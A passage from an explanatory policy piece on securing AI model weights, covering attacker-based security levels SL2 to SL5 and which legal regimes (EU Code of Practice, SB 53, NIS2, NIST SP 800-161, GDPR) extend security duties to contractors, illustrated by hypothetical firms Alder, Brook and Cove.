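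| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the scale to recommend how well to protect models as they become more dangerous. A draft of the EU Code specified SL3, but the final version instead has each signatory describe the attackers it expects. This is more flexible but makes developers harder to compare.

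The levels also help in assessing partners that hold model weights. If a developer has SL4 protection and sends the weights to a hosting firm with SL2, a thief only needs to beat SL2. The scale is of little use for partners without weights, because it doesn't cover distillation through an API or the theft of training methods.

### Which duties reach the partner?

| Rule | Who has the duty | How it reaches a partner |
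|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed | Through screening of contractors with possible access to weights, and otherwise through contracts |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Only through contracts |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Directly for many cloud companies, and through customers' checks for their suppliers |
| NIST SP 800-161 | Nobody outside government, unless a contract requires it | Through contract terms passed down to subcontractors |

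Personal data is the main exception to this reliance on contracts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, directly requires a company that processes personal data for another to keep the data secure, get permission before using sub-suppliers and report a breach to its customer without undue delay. The same company may have no comparable duty to protect a developer's labelling guidelines or API key, which could be worth far more.

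Brook trains no large models and, with twelve employees, is probably too small for NIS2. Unless it handles personal data, it owes Alder little beyond what their contract says. Cove owes Alder even less, and if it finds Alder's key in an error report, it may have no duty to tell anyone except Brook.
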